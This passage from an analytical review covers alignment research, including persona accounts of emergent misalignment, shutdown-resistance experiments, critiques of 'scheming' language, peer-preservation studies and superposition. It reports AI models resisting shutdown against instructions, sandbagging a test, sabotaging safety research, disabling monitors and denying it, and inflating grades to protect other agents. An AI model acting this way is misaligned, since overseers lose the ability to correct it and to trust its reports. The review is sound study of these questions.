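Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the larger Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small number of extra ones, and with full fine-tuning, which can adjust every parameter. After LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. LoRA also moved the model's activations towards a misaligned persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it, at least on the researchers' original measure.

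The persona account gives no reason to expect this difference, since the same examples should be the same evidence about the Assistant whichever parameters the training adjusts. Drake and Eberstadt explain it by treating the persona as a shortcut. When a method can make only limited changes, making the Assistant worse in general may be the easiest way to make insecure code more likely. Full fine-tuning can change the model enough to teach it insecure code without making the Assistant worse in general. They add that it also matters how closely the training data resembles the test questions, because full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which is closer to those questions than code is, did lead to broad misalignment.

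Soligo and colleagues also found that general misalignment is the easier solution. They could get a model to learn only the narrow task by penalising it for changing its other answers, but the general solution fitted the training data better and withstood disturbances better. Evans argues that an assistant who is malicious only about Python and kind about everything else would be a strange character, rarely found in the pre-training data. This is compatible with Soligo and colleagues' finding and gives a reason why the general solution should be easier.

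The effect of intervening on the persona direction also depends on the method. Drake and Eberstadt took the direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. This produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the direction from a model that had already learned bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But when they steered the model away from the direction during full fine-tuning on the same kind of advice, the rate rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a smaller one. Steering in random directions did not raise the rate.

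Removing the persona and steering away from it during training had opposite effects in different experiments, although the two interventions sound alike. Nadaf gives Drake and Eberstadt's explanation that steering pushes the model past neutral to the opposite side and training then compensates by pushing back, whereas removing the persona leaves nothing to push against. Nadaf also found a difference between removing the subspace from the activations and preventing parameter updates from using it. Restricting the updates left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction.

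The misalignment direction can also depend on the fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice, and 4.5% of its answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction from a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. If both datasets brought out the same misaligned persona, we would expect removing either direction to lower the rate.

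### Does good character spread?

If bad examples can make the Assistant's behaviour worse in general, good examples should be able to improve it in general too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would do this for older Claude models, which had sometimes behaved badly in fictional ethical dilemmas. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, training on similar dilemmas suppressed the behaviour in the original test but did not reduce misalignment in separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own worked better, and cut its misbehaviour in the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

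The persona account suggests a reason: good behaviour in a familiar kind of test is weak evidence of good character, because an assistant that had only learned how to pass the test would behave the same way. Such an assistant would find it harder to explain to a worried user why one course of action is right.

But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection model, wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training does spread. To predict which training will spread, however, the rule for weighing characters would have to identify the successful kinds beforehand, and it isn't clear that it can.

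OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports limited effects from training a model on documents about AIs between pre-training and post-training. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model's behaviour worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. Documents about aligned AIs made no substantial difference in realistic conversations and tasks. By contrast, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that documents at this stage could change what a model learned later. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different statements of principles. The persona rule implies this, since the same evidence should lead to different conclusions when the characters start with different weights.

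In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections to about a tenth of their pre-training documents. In each reflection, an assistant comments on the text according to a set of principles. After pre-training, they taught the models to answer users in the same voice. The models then chose better actions in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. With a model of 3 billion parameters, adding the reflections from the start of pre-training led to a rate of misaligned choices 19 percentage points lower than adding them only near the end. With a smaller model, the gap was about 4 points.

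Minder and colleagues designed the method with the persona selection model in mind, so the prediction came before the result. They also thought that post-training must connect the Assistant to the character from pre-training. This could have proved wrong, but the benefits did shrink when they used ordinary answers that did not match that character. Still, the models are very small by late-2026 standards, and good answers to multiple-choice dilemmas do not show that a model would behave well in a long task.

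### The account on the five tests

In its general form, the persona account rules out few results. It can explain a model that admits to being misaligned as a villain, one that denies it as a liar, and one that misbehaves only in prompts about fishing trips as having a conditional persona. More specific versions can fail, and some have. Li and colleagues' ablation experiment and the inverted personas contradict the idea that all harmful datasets bring out one character with one direction. The account can be properly tested only when its users say which characters they have in mind and what those characters would do.

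The persona account passes the test of predicting results before they are found, because it later predicted both the early persona directions and the reflections in pre-training. It did not predict emergent misalignment, the result people most often cite in its favour. It deserves less credit for predicting inoculation prompting, because the teaching control had already pointed to it.

Whether the persona account predicts better than a simple baseline, distance from the training data, depends on what we want to predict. Distance has the better record for predicting where a fine-tuned model will misbehave. The persona account is much more useful for predicting whether a dataset will cause broad harm and what the harm will look like. A fair test would use new datasets and compare two forecasters, one who knows only the distances and the past rates for similar data, and another who also names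 the character that each dataset suggests. Until someone runs this test, we can't say which approach is better overall.

The persona account most clearly passes the test of guiding a successful intervention. Researchers looking for characters inside models found features and subspaces that raise and lower misalignment far more than random ones do. But the account is not enough to determine which intervention to choose. A developer who reasoned that steering away from a bad persona must be safe could have doubled the misbehaviour.

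The persona account partly carries over to other models and training setups. Similar features turn up in models from different companies, and 80,000 Hours describes a case closer to ordinary practice, in which a Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning went on to sabotage safety research. But the directions don't always transfer from one dataset to another, and in one model the effect nearly vanished when the training method changed. People who use the account can't yet predict where it will stop working, although distance and the capacity of the training method seem to be two of the things they would need to know.

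## "Self-preservation" and "scheming" as explanations of agent behaviour

The persona account predicts a model's behaviour from the character it is playing. Researchers who study agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by acting on a computer, more often explain behaviour by goals. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a simple task on a computer that was due to shut down before they could finish. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes prevented the shutdown and completed the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite explicit instructions in the prompt not to interfere.

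The rate varied widely between models. It also depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, and on where it appeared. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction in the developer's system prompt than in the user's message, although one might expect them to take the system prompt more seriously.

Some people call this behaviour self-preservation. That only repeats the result if they mean that the model kept itself running. But if they mean that the model has a drive to keep existing, they should expect it to resist shutdown in other situations too, including some where rival explanations predict that it won't.

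### Three explanations of shutdown resistance

A model with a survival drive would try to keep running regardless of its task. A model with a drive to finish tasks would treat shutdown as another obstacle to finishing. A third explanation is that the instructions are unclear, because the user asked the model both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown without saying which matters more.

All three predict some resistance in the original experiment, so repeating it can't separate them. Two changes to the experiment can.

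| Explanation | If the prompt says that shutdown takes priority | If no task is left to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Survival drive | Resistance continues | Resistance continues |
| Drive to finish the task | Resistance continues | Resistance stops |
| Unclear instructions | Resistance stops | Resistance stops |

These predictions assume that the drives are strong. A model with a weak drive might comply whenever the user clearly asks for a shutdown, and would then comply in both experiments.

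Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports both tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a setting modelled on Palisade's. The model had to solve a series of maths problems and submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away.

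By this measure, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs when nobody had mentioned shutdown beforehand, and in 84% when the user had told it to allow one. When the user added that this instruction took precedence over all others, it complied every time. Trying to save its work first also counted as a failure, so the 7% figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The researchers then told Gemini that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped. A survival drive would be most likely to appear here, but Gemini still complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with each of these prompts. When the shutdown request came only after the model had given its answers, all three models always complied.

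These results are strong evidence against a strong survival drive in the three models. They can't rule out rare resistance, because a model that resisted 0.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of complying in all 1,000 runs. They also can't rule out a weak drive. Researchers could test for one by offering the model two equally good ways to end a job, only one of which shuts it down, without saying whether shutdown is desirable. A model that even mildly prefers to stay on should choose the option without shutdown more than half the time.

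A later replication had the same result for one of the models, o4-mini. It was a course participant's one-week project, published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, and it used Palisade's own code. In 100 runs, o4-mini bypassed the shutdown about 15% of the time, somewhat less than the 23.4% Palisade had found. In another 100 runs, with prompts based on Google DeepMind's, it never bypassed the shutdown. If the true rate had still been 15%, the chance of seeing no cases in 100 runs would have been about one in eleven million.

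Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed a survival drive, and agreed that something like a drive to finish tasks explained much of the behaviour. But they had also told models that the shutdown instruction took precedence, and some still resisted. Unclear priorities are a poor explanation for those models, and a drive to finish the task looks more likely. Testing them with no task left would show whether that drive is enough to explain their resistance.

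### What counts as an unclear instruction

"Unclear instructions" may cover two different problems. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it always wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish its task or at least keep its progress. In 89% of these runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. One of the Google DeepMind researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking a key will end the game early may assume that the puzzle is to take the key without ending the game.

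A commenter found this hard to accept, because the instruction had been fairly plain. Someone taking a maths quiz who has agreed to let a stranger take their pen wouldn't normally hide the pen. We could test the escape-room explanation by telling the model that the shutdown is genuine, without saying which instruction has priority. If the model had taken the message for a puzzle, it should then resist less. If it was unsure which instruction mattered more, the change should make little difference.

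Gerson and Aditya, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, attribute the shutdown case to unclear instructions rather than self-preservation. This goes further than Google DeepMind, which concluded only that the setting was too confusing to measure a preference for survival and allowed that the model might have a mild one.

Gerson and Aditya also examined a model that seemed to fail an arithmetic test on purpose. DeepSeek R1 read that the testers wanted to find out whether they could deploy it and would not deploy models scoring above 50%. It scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could get nearly every question right. It might have been trying to avoid the consequences of a high score, which included having some of its knowledge removed. But its reasoning suggested that it thought the testers wanted to deploy it and therefore wanted a low score. Two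 sets of changes meant to correct this misunderstanding reduced the share of runs with low scores to 6.5% and 4.2%.

But the changes didn't only make the testers' wishes clearer. One version included a note to ignore the passage about consequences, and the other put that passage at the bottom of a longer document. A model that did care about the consequences might therefore have set them aside or overlooked them. A more informative test would leave the passage where it was and add one sentence saying that the testers want the highest score the model can achieve.

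### A reason to survive, or a wish to

One commenter on Google DeepMind's post raised a more basic disagreement by distinguishing two reasons a model might resist shutdown. In narrow instrumental reasoning, the model notices that shutdown would stop it from finishing a task, so it resists as a means to finishing. Alternatively, the model might have a general tendency to preserve itself, which it learned in training and brings to every situation. The commenter thought that narrow instrumental reasoning and a habit of following instructions could explain everything in the experiment.

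Another commenter thought this distinction mattered little. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that is still running, so a capable model could work this out anew in each conversation without any lasting wish to survive. It would not be surprising that clear instructions can still override this conclusion in current models. But developers can't list every harmful step that might help with some task, and an instruction about shutdown doesn't prevent the other steps.

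The defender of the distinction replied that it matters because it affects what people can do about each kind of goal. If a model's goal comes from its prompt, whoever writes the prompt can add limits that override the goal. A goal that the model carries from one conversation to the next would be much harder to limit this way. The main dispute is therefore whether general limits work, or only limits that mention the particular behaviour.

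Both expected the model to keep resisting in this experiment even if it was given a general statement that its real goal is to do what the user intends. The defender's reason was that the model can't tell what the user intends in such a strange situation. If that is right, the statement should work in an ordinary situation, such as when an office routinely turns off its computers at six. If it failed there too, we would have more reason to worry about the model taking harmful steps that nobody had thought to forbid.

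Someone else suggested giving a model its goal through fine-tuning instead of in the prompt. One of the Google DeepMind researchers expected this to produce stronger resistance. That prediction could be wrong, and we would learn more about lasting goals from a definite result either way than from another hundred thousand maths quizzes.

### What went wrong with talking apes

The word "scheming" covers more than resistance to shutdown. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2025) define it as pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. They think research on scheming has repeated mistakes from attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

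A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". She might have been coining a phrase for a new animal, naming the water and then the bird, or combining two signs by luck. To tell which, we would need to know how often she produced combinations that made no sense, but her trainers had mostly written down the impressive ones.

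The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to do even better with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, and filmed every exchange between Nim and his trainers. The videos showed that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. One of Nim's longest "sentences" was sixteen signs asking for an orange repeatedly, in no particular order. Terrace proposed the simpler explanation that the apes had learned to keep signing more or less at random until someone gave them what they wanted.

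Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in work on AI. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and lied about having poor eyesight. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed models to answer certain questions wrongly, and the models did, as we would expect from models that follow instructions.

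They also complain that researchers rarely say how they would expect a model to behave if it were not scheming. Suppose a user tells a model to recommend one dessert, and the model then reads that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two. A model that wavers between finishing a task and shutting down may also be responding to conflicting instructions, even though that sounds more threatening.

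The dessert experiment would make a good simple baseline and be easy to run. But "wavering" is a poor description of a model that prevents a shutdown in 97% of trials after being explicitly told not to. Such a model seems to have a fairly settled tendency to finish its task. Summerfield and colleagues are right that this tendency isn't enough to establish that the model has a goal of its own, and they don't deny that AI systems could scheme.

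Summerfield and colleagues also object to some of the psychological words. In one study, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and the researchers concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a program can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised experiments agreed that controls are essential for finding out how readily a model misbehaves. They matter less for some other purposes. For example, a single case in an artificial setting refutes a company's claim that its model never blackmails anyone. That case doesn't show that blackmail is likely in an ordinary office, but people who repeat such a story often miss the difference.

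### Changing the incentives

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, set out to address these criticisms, and registered their research questions in advance. They call the behaviour they study "unsanctioned", because "misaligned" would suggest that a model's values had caused it. In one of their 11 settings, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive should see. Its behaviour counts as unsanctioned if it withholds a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant.

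They independently varied 12 features of these settings over 628,653 runs with 23 models. Six were strategic, meaning features that an agent pursuing a goal should take into account, such as whether it was under threat and whether misbehaviour would achieve anything. The other six included the date and general instructions about how to behave.

The behaviour was rare, so Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust the settings until it appeared, which can create a false result. Suppose researchers keep rewording a prompt that threatens a model until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. Misbehaviour will probably become less common even if threats have no effect on the model, because the researchers chose a wording that happened to produce misbehaviour with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen models and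 combinations of features.

To compare the two groups of features, they measured how much each improved a statistical model's fit to the results. If the strategic features alone improve the fit by *A*, the others alone by *B*, and all 12 together by *C*, then

strategic share = (*A* − *B* + *C*) / 2*C*

With invented improvements of 60, 50 and 100, the strategic share is 110/200, or 55%. The actual share was between 30% and 70% for most models. The share depends on which features the researchers chose to include, so the results for single features are more useful.

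Giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with what people wanted, had the expected effect in 92% of the cases where the effect was clear. Threats had less consistent effects, which weakens the case for self-preservation as an explanation. Whether misbehaviour would achieve its purpose made little difference on average, although it should matter a great deal to a schemer. This may partly be because the prompts mentioned this information less prominently than the conflicts and threats, so some models may have missed it.

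Even a clear effect can have an innocent cause. In a setting where the user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase, some recent Claude models were especially sensitive to conflicting goals. They often failed to send the email because they had stopped to ask the user for clarification.

A fall in shutdown resistance can be just as hard to interpret. After new training, a model might resist less because it has a weaker drive to survive, or because it is less willing to interfere with any procedure people have set up. These two explanations lead us to expect different behaviour when the threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown procedure. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest comparing cases where interference would save the model with cases where it would make no difference.

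The researchers state that their work provides no direct evidence on whether models are misaligned or scheming. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the Institute's summary for a wider audience, goes further. It describes earlier cases of misbehaviour as "in part indicative of genuine misalignment", although the researchers had deliberately avoided the word "misalignment".

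### What plainer words leave out

Avoiding words such as "believe" and "intend" also makes it harder to distinguish lies from mistakes. Deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself, so we can't define deception without mentioning beliefs and intentions. A report that an agent "sent a false message" could describe either a mistake or a lie. An agent that is mistaken about a delivery date should give everyone the same wrong date and correct it when it sees the right one. An agent that is lying might give the true date to anyone able to check it, and use the true date in its own planning. Better information would help the mistaken agent, but might only help the lying agent to lie more convincingly.

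Someone who used only the plainer words might never think to run that comparison. This is the best argument for intentional language, and it fits Dennett's view that beliefs and desires can be real patterns in behaviour. *Model Incrimination* is about the same practical problem of working out whether a worrying action came from bad intent or from something harmless such as confusion.

Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who plays gangsters convincingly without being one. The researcher who defended the criticised experiments drew the opposite conclusion from this comparison, that psychological words suit the character. Marks and colleagues hold the same view. Both sides could accept it if they make clear whether they mean the assistant or the underlying model.

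Animal researchers have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating animal minds. According to Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?*, fear of anthropomorphism led twentieth-century scientists to explain animal behaviour without mental states, and later researchers were surprised to find complex cognition in crows, octopuses and honey bees. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, calls it the "mimicry trap" when people accept that a performance is good but dismiss it as mere imitation. One example is the eighteenth-century reception of the Black poet Phillis Wheatley.

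These cases show the risk of excessive caution, but they are not evidence that any language model schemes. "It's only imitating" can also become an explanation that fits every result. People who offer it, like people who suspect scheming, should say what an imitator would do differently from a schemer.

### Words with a second meaning

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines technical terms that also have a richer everyday meaning. Readers may take an "agent" to be something with intentions of its own, while an engineer may mean a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on its output. LaCroix and colleagues coined "glosslighting" for using a term in a way that evokes its everyday meaning while remaining able to fall back on the technical one. They list "scheming" among such terms and stress that people can glosslight without intending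 to mislead.

The sandbagging study shows how this can happen. "Models can strategically underperform" sounds like a discovery about motives, but it describes the same result as "models gave wrong answers when we told them to", which would worry almost nobody. Much as with McDermott's blank labels, writers can prevent most of the confusion by replacing the term with its definition and checking whether their conclusion still follows.

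A term's everyday meaning can reassure people as well as alarm them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggested in October 2026 that "over-persistence" might explain why some of its agents had weakened their safety monitoring, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

If "over-persistence" means only that the agents went further than they should have, it only renames what they did. It could instead mean that the agents were too determined to finish their tasks. We would then expect them to work around a slow server or a missing permission as readily as a monitor, and to leave the monitor alone when it wasn't in their way. One of the agents also denied afterwards what it had done, which determination to finish a task doesn't obviously explain.

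### "Peer preservation"

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) introduced the term "peer-preservation" for behaviour that looks like self-preservation but protects another AI agent. In the experiments, a model had to grade another agent or manage the files it ran on, and doing the job properly would lead to that agent's shutdown. The prompts never asked the models to prevent the shutdown, but every model tested sometimes did, for example by inflating the other agent's grades. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of an agent it had worked well with in 99.7% of one type of trial.

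The researchers named the behaviour after observing it, and Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team did not know what caused it. They listed several possibilities, including role-playing, patterns in the training data, safety training that led the models to apply the idea of harm too broadly, and a real motive to preserve other models. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes their suggestion that the cause could be either a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity".

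If models act out of solidarity with other AIs, they should protect AIs more than people, while a general aversion to harm gives no reason for a difference. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* tested this by replacing the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, keeping the history of cooperation the same. Across four models, there was no significant difference between the AI and human conditions in how far the models bent the rules. With around 50 runs per condition, the test could easily have missed a gap of 15 percentage points, but the result gives little support for a strong loyalty to other AIs. "It favours colleagues it has worked well with" describes the findings at least as well as "peer preservation", and doesn't suggest that AIs are siding with each other.

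Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved differently from most of the others. It often refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. This fits an aversion to harm. It isn't scheming as Summerfield and colleagues define the word, because it wasn't covert.

Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* arranges such findings in three stages: models that protect themselves, agents that blackmail, and models that protect one another. Yang offers the stages as a way to organise the findings. Reading them as a sequence that each model goes through would be risky, because Gemini 3 Pro prevented its own shutdown in only 1% of trials when no other agent was present, yet protected other agents in up to 97%.

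The replication confirmed that models generally do more for agents with which they have a good history, although some rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It also measured one small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of post-training. The total amount of misbehaviour hardly changed but its form did, and the replication suggests that an underlying tendency was showing up in different behaviours. It adds that a model which shows none of the measured behaviours might still have the tendency. That may be true, but no result could count against this claim unless the replication specifies where else the tendency should appear.

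The label also does not help predict what happens when a model reasons for longer. In the replication, more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect other agents more often, but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 protect them less often.

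## Superposition: many features in few dimensions

Superposition began as a loose picture of how a network stores information, but within a few years researchers had drawn numerical predictions from it. The term "peer preservation" also began loosely, and it came with no estimate of how often models should protect one another.

Some neurons in image classifiers respond to one thing, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and in large language models a neuron with one clear meaning seems to be rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) proposed that this happens because networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as being in French, and each neuron counts as one dimension. If there are more features than neurons, some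 neurons have to help represent several features. The paper compared such a network to a noisy simulation of a much larger one, in which every feature would have its own neuron. The comparison leaves open how bad the noise would be, but this can be answered with geometry.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

Suppose each feature has its own direction, and the activations *h* are the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The dot product *h*·*d* then gives the strength of the feature with direction *d*. This value is exact if all the directions are perpendicular, but *m* dimensions allow only *m* perpendicular directions. If the directions overlap, each dot product also includes a small contribution from the other features present, which Elhage and colleagues call interference.

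For two vectors *u* and *v* of length one, the overlap is *u*·*v*. The squares of *v*'s *m* coordinates add up to 1, because its length is one. If *v* points in a random direction, no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/*m* on average. We can choose the axes so that *u* lies along one of them, which gives

average of (*u*·*v*)² = 1/*m*

With 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical overlap of √(1/4,096) = 1/64, or about 0.016, which means they are about 89 degrees apart. The number of directions that fit within any small fixed overlap grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a few thousand dimensions have room for far more than a few thousand features.

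A network can't use all its features at once, though. If *k* other features are present at full strength, their effects on a reading partly cancel, leaving a typical error of √(*k*/*m*), where *m* is the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, 40 other features cause an error of about 0.1, but 4,096 cause an error of 1, which is as large as the reading. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. This seems reasonable for language, since most sentences have nothing to do with Martin Luther King or music.

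*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Suppose a text is in French with probability *p* and, independently, mentions a dog with probability *p*. The network stores +1 for French alone, −1 for a dog alone and 0 for neither. A French text that mentions a dog is also stored as 0, so both features are wrongly read as absent. This happens with probability *p*², so the expected number of errors per text is 2*p*². If the network used the dimension only for French and always assumed there was no dog, the expected number of errors would be *p*. When each feature is present 1% of the time, sharing the dimension reduces the errors per text from 0.01 to 0.0002, a factor of 50. When each is present half the time, sharing has no advantage.

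Reading the values back requires a step that treats positive and negative numbers differently. The usual choice is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear reading can't account for more than half of the variance in either feature, however rare the features are.

### What small networks learn

A storage scheme can work on paper without any network ever learning it. To see whether networks do, Elhage and colleagues trained very small ones to compress a list of invented features, *x*, into fewer dimensions and then restore it. The network computes *h* = *Wx* and outputs

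*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

where the columns of *W* are the feature directions and *b* is a list of constants, which the network also learns. One network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs, like French and the dog. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

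Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon overlap by 0.31, so when one feature is present, its two neighbours seem faintly present too. A negative bias *b* can remove these false readings, but it also weakens the true ones.

Networks without the ReLU step never stored more features than they had dimensions. The idea of superposition therefore rules out some results, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that people could have dismissed the idea if networks had turned out unable to store extra features. But the researchers had chosen conditions that favour superposition, and thought it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks.

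The geometry may also explain why tiny changes to an input can make a network misclassify it. Small pushes along many overlapping directions could add up to a large false reading. Shi and colleagues describe a test of this by Stevinson and colleagues on small artificial classifiers. When the classifier had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attacks failed. The evidence from ordinary deep networks is less direct.

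Polysemantic neurons, the original puzzle, are weak evidence for superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions that both lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features even though there are enough dimensions for both. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the mixing in trained models comes from such rotated directions and how much from a shortage of dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues found language model neurons that each responded to a particular compound word and to unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons picked out the compound almost perfectly. We would expect this if the model spread the feature over shared neurons, but they did not try to show that there were more features than neurons.

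### How loss depends on width

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses the geometry to predict how much a language model improves as its width, *m*, increases. Developers already knew that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls along a regular curve as models get larger, but they didn't know why the curve has that shape.

In a small network with little superposition, the loss comes from the features the network leaves out, so the benefit of extra width depends on how common those features are. With strong superposition, every feature has a direction and the loss comes from interference. When feature *j* is present, the reading for feature *i* is off by roughly the overlap between their directions. The loss uses the squared error, and the average squared overlap is about 1/*m* in a network of width *m*, so doubling the width should halve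 this part of the loss. It did so in the small networks for a wide range of feature frequencies.

To apply this to real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary (a word or part of a word) as a feature. They then fitted the loss *L* with

*L* = *C*/*m*ᵃ + *L*₀

where *L*₀ is the part that width doesn't affect, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The theory predicts that *a* is 1. Across four families of models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters, the fitted value was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on another family, Chinchilla, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. At 0.91, doubling the width reduces the first term by 47% instead of 50%.

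This is a good match for such a simple theory, and the result could have been very different. The frequency of the *i*th most common token is roughly proportional to 1/*i*. With these frequencies, a network with little superposition should have an exponent close to 0, so widening it would hardly help.

Liu and colleagues also found that the directions for different tokens in the model's output matrix have an average squared overlap of roughly 1/*m*. This is less informative because, with many more tokens than dimensions, the average can't be much lower than 1/*m* however the directions are arranged. It could have been much higher, though, if the directions had bunched together.

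Superposition isn't the only possible explanation for the exponent either. Liu and colleagues mention another theory, in which many parts of a network do the same task and their errors average out. It predicts the same dependence on width, but they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. The derivation also covers only width, while real models get deeper as they get wider, and Liu and colleagues expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters. As Shi and colleagues point out, the overlaps come from the output matrix alone, so they are not evidence about the layers in between.

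An intervention would be more convincing. In the small networks, more superposition meant a lower loss at the same width, and Liu and colleagues suggest that encouraging it could help small language models match larger ones. Developers could train several language models of equal width with different amounts of superposition and see whether the loss changes as predicted.

### Sparse autoencoders

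If features are sparse and have directions, researchers should be able to recover them from the activations. Mathematicians have shown that one can often reconstruct a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if most of the numbers in the long list are zero. They usually know the directions in advance, but researchers studying a language model have to find those as well.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train for this purpose. Its input is the list of activations, *x*, from one layer of the language model. It turns *x* into a much longer list *z*, often 32 times as long, and then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

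*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d*z* + *b*_d

Each column of *W*_d is a candidate for a feature's direction, and the matching entry of *z* gives the feature's strength. Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second part penalises activity in *z*, so that most entries stay at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer designs limit the number of active entries directly. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. After training, they collect the texts that activate an entry most strongly, and either they or a language model describe what the texts have in common.

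*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was one of the first papers to apply sparse autoencoders to language models. Early autoencoders for small models had entries for things like DNA sequences and legal terms. Researchers have since trained one with 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million of which were in use, and another with 16 million on GPT-4. They chose these sizes, so the totals don't show how many features the models have.

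An autoencoder can minimise its loss without finding the model's own features. Suppose it has one entry for words that begin with S and another for "snake". It can reduce its penalty by leaving the S entry at zero for "snake" and building the S direction into the snake entry. Anyone using the S entry to find words that begin with S would then miss the word "snake". This problem is known as absorption. Shi and colleagues report that a design with nested groups of entries reduced it from 0.49 to 0.05 on a test of first letters, but explained slightly less of the activations.

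Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested recovery on artificial data whose true features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. When all the features were equally common, TopK, a design that limits the number of active entries for each input, recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK, which limits only the average number, recovered 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance in the data, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good.

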